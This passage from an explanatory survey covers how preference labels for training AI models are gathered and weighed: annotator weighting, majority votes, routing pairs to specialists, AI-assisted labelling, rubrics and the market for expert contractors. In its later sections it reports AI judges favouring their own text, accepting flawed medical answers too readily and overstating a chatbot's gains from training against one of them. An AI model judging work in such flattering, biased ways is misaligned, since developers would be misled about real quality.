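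*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses preference labels but requires every annotator to judge every pair. It measures how strongly any two annotators' choices are correlated. If their errors are independent and each side of a pair is better half the time, the correlation should be (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the two annotators' accuracies. It is 0.48 for annotators who are 90% and 80% accurate, and zero if either one guesses at random. The method, a spectral meta-learner, uses the full table of correlations to calculate a weight for each annotator without iterating.

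Chhan and colleagues simulated 300 crowds of 7 to 15 people comparing clips of a walking robot, with most error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than the plain majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. It helped most when some people were much more accurate than others. In a crowd where the weighted labels were about four points more accurate, the robots trained on them also performed better. The simulated people made errors independently, so the results don't show how well the method works when many people tend to make the same mistakes.

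### More labels per item or more items

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair to cover as many pairs as possible, although a majority vote of three labels was more accurate. A rough calculation supports this choice. If a label is right with probability q, the information it provides for training is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)². One label with q = 0.72 scores 0.19, so three labels on three different pairs score 0.58 in total. Three labels on the same pair produce one majority label with q = 0.81, which scores 0.38. Labeling different pairs gives about 50% more information, as well as more varied examples.

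This assumes that errors are random and new pairs cost almost nothing. If a specialist has to write each problem, a second or third label may be cheap by comparison. A developer also needs some items labeled by more than one annotator to find out how much annotators disagree and which ones are unreliable.

Test sets need more labels per item than training sets, since a wrong reference answer counts against every model that gets the item right. Hakimi and colleagues therefore collected 4,350 labels for the 1,200 comments in the test set and one label for each of the 3,800 training comments.

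If the first two of three annotators agree on an item, the third can't change the majority, so the third label can be skipped without losing accuracy. Two annotators who are each 80% accurate agree 68% of the time, so stopping early takes an average of 2.32 labels per item instead of three. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) extends this idea with a method that stops collecting labels on an item once confidence in the answer is high enough. In its simulations, 15,000 labels covered 3,000 items at five labels each, with an error rate of 0.86% under majority voting. The method covered about 23% or 50% more items with the same number of labels, depending on the conditions.

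A developer can also pay for better labels instead of more of them. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with weaker ones at 10 cents. On average across five two-option tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, because 64 good ones were too few to train on. A mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. The thresholds depend on the tasks and prices, but the results suggest that cheap labels become less worthwhile as the budget grows.

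### What a majority vote hides

The calculations so far assume that one answer is right. If careful people prefer response A to response B by 60% to 40%, a majority vote of five will favour A 68% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes will learn a score gap of 0.77, compared with 0.41 from single labels, so voting makes a mild preference look like a fairly strong one. With enough votes per pair, A would win almost every time.

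Votes also produce a winner when annotators have no real preference, only the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Five people clicking at random will still split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 on 37.5% of pairs, on average.

Stiennon and colleagues give an example where annotators disagreed and there were reasons to choose either of two summaries. In the original Reddit post, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers more of her worries but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offence. Four annotators chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. A majority label would record the fuller summary as the better one, just as it would if all seven had chosen it.

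Leaving out pairs that annotators disagree on can make a reward model less accurate, as Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the Reddit data: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one random sample. The reward model trained on the range was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

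Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with the SummEval experts' ratings of news summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
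| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Training on pairs with high agreement produced the best judge of factual consistency, while training on pairs with a range of agreement levels produced the best judge of coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor think that annotators agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that a model trained only on such pairs can rely on superficial features. The random sample also did well, so a developer probably doesn't need to select pairs by agreement. The study covers one task and small training sets. It also doesn't show that disagreement is useful in itself, since the most disputed pairs made the worst training data.

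This is compatible with Huang and colleagues getting better results after they left out the 29% of MultiPref pairs they counted as ties. When annotators split evenly on a pair, their labels give almost no information about which response people prefer, but a 70 to 30 split still gives some.

Disagreement can also reveal groups with different aims. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people training a robot. Eleven wanted it to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the four got clearly lower weights than the others. With 150 people, 40 of them in the minority, software separated the two groups so well that voting within each group gave almost perfect labels. After more training, the robot could run forward and jump high at once, so the two groups chose the same clips and their labels no longer revealed their different aims.

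An analysis like this requires every individual label and a record of who gave it. Public preference datasets often lack one or the other. A developer who keeps both can still take a majority vote later, but nobody can recover the individual choices from the majority label.

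## Dividing the work among crowd workers, specialists and AI models

A majority vote settles disagreements among crowd workers by taking the more popular answer, but disagreement also suggests that an item is hard, which can help a developer decide who should look at it next. In routing, cheap annotators label everything first, and a specialist labels only the items that seem to need one.

### Sending split votes to a specialist

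Suppose three crowd workers compare each pair of answers about drug safety, and each worker is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs and all three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7%. They are therefore unanimous on 37% of pairs, and right on 93% of those. A pharmacist who is right 85% of the time labels the other 63%. Overall accuracy is:

0.343 + 0.63 × 0.85 = 0.879

If a pharmacist's label costs ten times as much as a crowd worker's, the average cost per pair is 3 + 0.63 × 10 = 9.3 units. The pharmacist alone would cost 10 units and be right on 85% of pairs. The saving is small because most pairs still reach her. Using two crowd workers per pair instead of three saves much more:

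| Who labels | Accuracy | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers, majority vote | 78% | 3 |
| Two crowd workers, pharmacist if they disagree | 85% | 6.2 |
| Three crowd workers, pharmacist unless unanimous | 88% | 9.3 |
| Pharmacist alone | 85% | 10 |

The benefit also depends on prices. With three crowd workers, routing is cheaper than using the pharmacist alone only if one of her labels costs more than about eight crowd labels. With two, the threshold is about three and a half. A specialist at the median advertised rate of $50 an hour costs about four times as much as a Prolific worker at $12, so if they work at the same speed, only the two-worker version saves money. Both versions would save money if the specialist were a lawyer at $400 an hour.

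The example assumes that the pharmacist is as accurate on the pairs that divide the crowd as on the rest, but those pairs are probably harder. If she is right on 80% of them and 94% of the others, her average is still 85%, but the accuracy of three-worker routing drops to 85% too.

The example also assumes that the workers' mistakes are independent. The earlier crowd was right 80% of the time on most pairs, but only 30% of the time on the fifth of pairs where the dangerous answer sounded more sensible. With that crowd, routing would still be right on 85% of all pairs, at a cost of 8.1 units, but on only 56% of the deceptive pairs. The workers would all choose the wrong answer on about a third of the deceptive pairs, so the pharmacist would never see those pairs.

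To catch such errors, a developer can send the pharmacist a random sample of the unanimous pairs. Sending her a tenth of them would add about half a unit to the average cost. If the developer knows that a subject is dangerous, it can send every pair on that subject straight to her.

### An AI model as the first annotator

An AI model can do the first round for less than a cent per label, but a single label can't show disagreement. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the labels that are probably wrong:

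1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs. It mostly learns patterns that many labels share, so a label that its scores contradict is more likely to be a mistake.
3. People label some of the doubtful pairs. Where the contradiction is strongest, the method simply reverses GPT-4o's label.
4. A new reward model trains on the people's labels, which count several times over, and on the GPT-4o labels that seem most reliable. The process then repeats.

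On Anthropic's 2022 chats, GPT-4o alone matched 74.7% of the reference labels. The final reward model matched 89.6% after people had labelled a number of pairs equal to 6% of the full dataset. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labelling equal to 7% of the dataset. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less, and repeating the process without human labels hardly helped.

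The researchers then trained language models on the labels. On the chats, the resulting model beat its starting version 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a model trained entirely on human labels. The difference is small, and an AI model judged the comparisons. The 89.6% figure is surprisingly high, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the original crowd workers only 63% of the time. The reference labels were probably more consistent than ordinary crowd labels, so the method might do less well on a new project.

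If GPT-4o makes the same mistake throughout, the reward model will learn it and nobody will check those pairs. Unanimous crowd labels can hide a shared mistake in the same way. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore ask people to check a small sample of the labels that seem most reliable, though it covers less than 0.1% of the data.

A router can also decide how much reasoning the AI model should do. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling items in online shopping. The system estimates whether a model can answer an item directly, would benefit from reasoning at length, or is likely to be wrong either way. It sends items in the last group to people.

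### People who use AI openly

A project can let annotators use AI tools under set rules instead of banning chatbots, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which produced a family of reward models. The project's annotators, fewer than 20 in all, could consult search engines and leading chatbots. They had to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents, less than the dollar or more that Lambert gives as typical.

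AI models then labelled more pairs, after seeing up to eight similar ones that people had labelled. The researchers chose which kinds of pairs to collect next based on the reward model's mistakes on the human-labelled pairs. They then used automatic filters to build a training set of 26 million pairs.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared ways of labelling by having people and AI models relabel pairs that annotators had already verified. The table shows how often the new labels matched the old ones.

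| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| People and AI models together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Adding AI models to human work raised agreement by six points on objective pairs, where one response is better on grounds that most people would accept, such as correct facts or working code. The gain on subjective pairs was only one point, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favours the combined methods, because the original labels came from people who had used AI tools. The examples in the last row came from the same set of labels, so the models may partly have learned these annotators' habits from them.

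A second experiment avoids this problem by evaluating the reward models trained on the labels. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers added each set to the same starting data.

| Annotators' working conditions | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No added labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
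| Also search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

In an earlier check, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be chance. The last gain is probably real, but it isn't entirely due to AI models, since the annotators also got search engines and stricter instructions. In a separate test, filtering the data with AI models alone improved the score by only 0.1 points.

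Liu, Zeng and colleagues say that AI models with tools were the only practical way to judge some technical pairs without paying for specialists. They didn't test whether specialists would have done better. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the results provide less evidence about matters of taste.

### Specialists who train others or write the criteria

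A specialist can affect many more labels by training other annotators than by labelling items herself. In *MENLO*, a Meta project, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) studied whether chatbots sound like native speakers in 47 language varieties. Outside firms recruited native speakers, who had to pass a screening test. For each language, the researchers trained one or two expert annotators, who gave the others feedback and set trusted answers for some items. At least three people rated each pair of responses on a scale from 1 to 5, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.84.

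In a pilot, 75% of ratings of the same response were within a point of each other. The figure rose to 80% in the full project, after the researchers revised the prompts and guidelines and built a new annotation tool. The experts' feedback may also have helped, but the researchers changed too many things at once to measure its effect.

Specialists can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI model then applies. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, a pharmacist might award points for a warning about bleeding and deduct them for suggesting aspirin, which also raises the risk. If she spends two hours on the rubric at $100 an hour and the model uses it to grade 1,000 responses, her work costs 20 cents per response. If she spent two minutes judging each response herself, it would cost more than $3 per response.

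凤凰网 describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took hours and was then reviewed by others. According to the article, a computer can check whether code runs, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to create one.

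Rubrics work only if specialists can put their standards into words and the model applies them as intended, and either step can fail. In Lin and colleagues' study, adding the business experts' written criteria usually made a small model worse at predicting the experts' scores, and physicians grading health answers often disagreed about a single criterion.

Whitehouse and colleagues measured how much rubrics help AI judges pick the better of two responses or correctly call a tie. When eight models rated one response at a time, a rubric raised their accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average. When they saw both responses together, the rubric added only about one point. Showing them both responses helped far more than the rubric did, raising accuracy by 10 to 18 points. Even then, the best model without special training was right only 59% of the time.

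### How AI judges compare with both groups

On the SummEval news summaries, AI judges agree more with the experts than with the crowd. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had models from the Qwen2.5 family rate all 1,600 summaries. The largest model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. For the smallest model, one sixty-fourth the size, the correlation with the experts was only 0.13. Increasing model size improved agreement only with the experts.

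Haldar and colleagues found similar results with two other models. Both models agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On consistency, one model had an alpha of 0.65 with the experts, while the crowd's was negative. On fluency, both models disagreed with the experts, as the crowd had.

The crowd workers shared a standard, but it had little to do with which system had written a summary. The system explained about 1% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 27% in the experts' ratings, so a developer choosing between systems would learn almost nothing from the crowd. But the experts had seen each other's scores before their second round, and an individual expert still matched the other experts better than the AI judge did (0.76 against 0.55).

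Studies of newer AI judges have mixed results, and the judges do best where they check separate criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design software specifications, two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of 852 yes-or-no checks, and a single AI judgement agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, the AI judges and a security expert used the same rubric, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.94. The study used only one expert, so it's unclear whether a second would have agreed as closely.

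AI judges did worse when they compared whole medical answers without such a list. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists and leading AI models compared the same answers to questions that had come up in patient care. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but not about the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models' judgments also showed larger differences between systems than the specialists' did.

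The rubrics may not explain the better results, because medical answers may be harder to judge than software specifications. Low agreement with specialists can also reflect disagreement among the specialists. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate training, mostly in computing or AI, compared research reports. Two of them agreed 58% of the time, while an AI judge agreed with one of them 68% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, and the plausible range for the judge's agreement is 54% to 80%.

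### Errors that AI judges bring with them

AI judges don't get tired, but they can repeat the same error thousands of times. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists two known biases: AI judges may favour a response because of its position, and they tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. Shuffling the responses addresses the position bias but not the preference for their own text. A judge trained on crowd workers' preferences can also learn the crowd's preference for long or confident responses, which then affects every label it gives.

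AI judges can also be too generous. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested how models answer when a question leaves out an important detail. The stricter of the study's independent clinicians accepted 52% of a sample of 50 responses, while four AI judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more.

Whitehouse and colleagues saw a similar problem after training a chatbot with one of their own AI judges as the reward model. In ten languages, human raters preferred the new version to the old one 56% of the time, while another of the trained judges preferred it 70% of the time. Human raters' average score rose by 0.36 points and that judge's by 0.86, so a developer relying on the judge would have thought the improvement more than twice as large. The researchers suspect that AI judges favor text that exaggerates the features of native speech.

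Adding AI judges doesn't reliably improve agreement with human judgements. In *SLR-Eval*, a majority vote of nine AI judgements agreed with the two reviewers slightly more often than a single judgement did. But in the comparison of clinical tools, combining several models gave an average correlation of −0.07 with the specialists, worse than either Gemini or Claude alone. In the study of missing information, adding judges also didn't bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'.

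*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that agreement between models can be a misleading sign of accuracy. The study gave older models 1,000 items that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had already labelled. Working alone, the models matched 64% to 69% of the expert labels on average. When three models discussed their answers, their accuracy improved somewhat, but their agreement became almost perfect.

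### The growing market for specialists

AI companies now spend heavily on specialist work, and Mercor's revenue is the best-documented example. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. About 91% of this revenue came from AI model developers, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of it to its contractors.

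The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That fits fairly well with Mercor's revenue, which was running at $2 billion a year in June. Two thirds of that revenue is about $3.7 million a day. If 30,000 is the number of contractors who work in a given week, as 凤凰网 reports, they earn about $930 a week on average.

Advertised pay varies widely, even within a field. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform advertised $300 an hour in early December 2026 and the lowest-paying $24, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. An hourly rate is also a poor guide to yearly income, because projects can end early. The writer whom Mercor hired through an AI interview had worked for two days when her first project stopped, and the company cancelled it a few days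 later.

These figures show that specialist work is growing rapidly, but not that crowd work is shrinking. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace part of human feedback, possibly including specialist labelling. Mercor bought a company that builds such environments in July 2026.

AI companies pay specialists because they expect the work to improve models, but this spending doesn't measure the improvement. Controlled comparisons are better evidence, although they are much smaller in scale. In Donhauser and colleagues' study of restaurant reviews, expert labels produced clearly better models than crowd labels only on the harder task. In the Skywork experiment, better-equipped annotators produced a better reward model, but they weren't specialists in every subject they judged. A more direct test would be to spend the same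 amount on crowd labels, specialist labels and specialist-written rubrics, train the same model on each, and have other specialists judge the results without knowing which was which.
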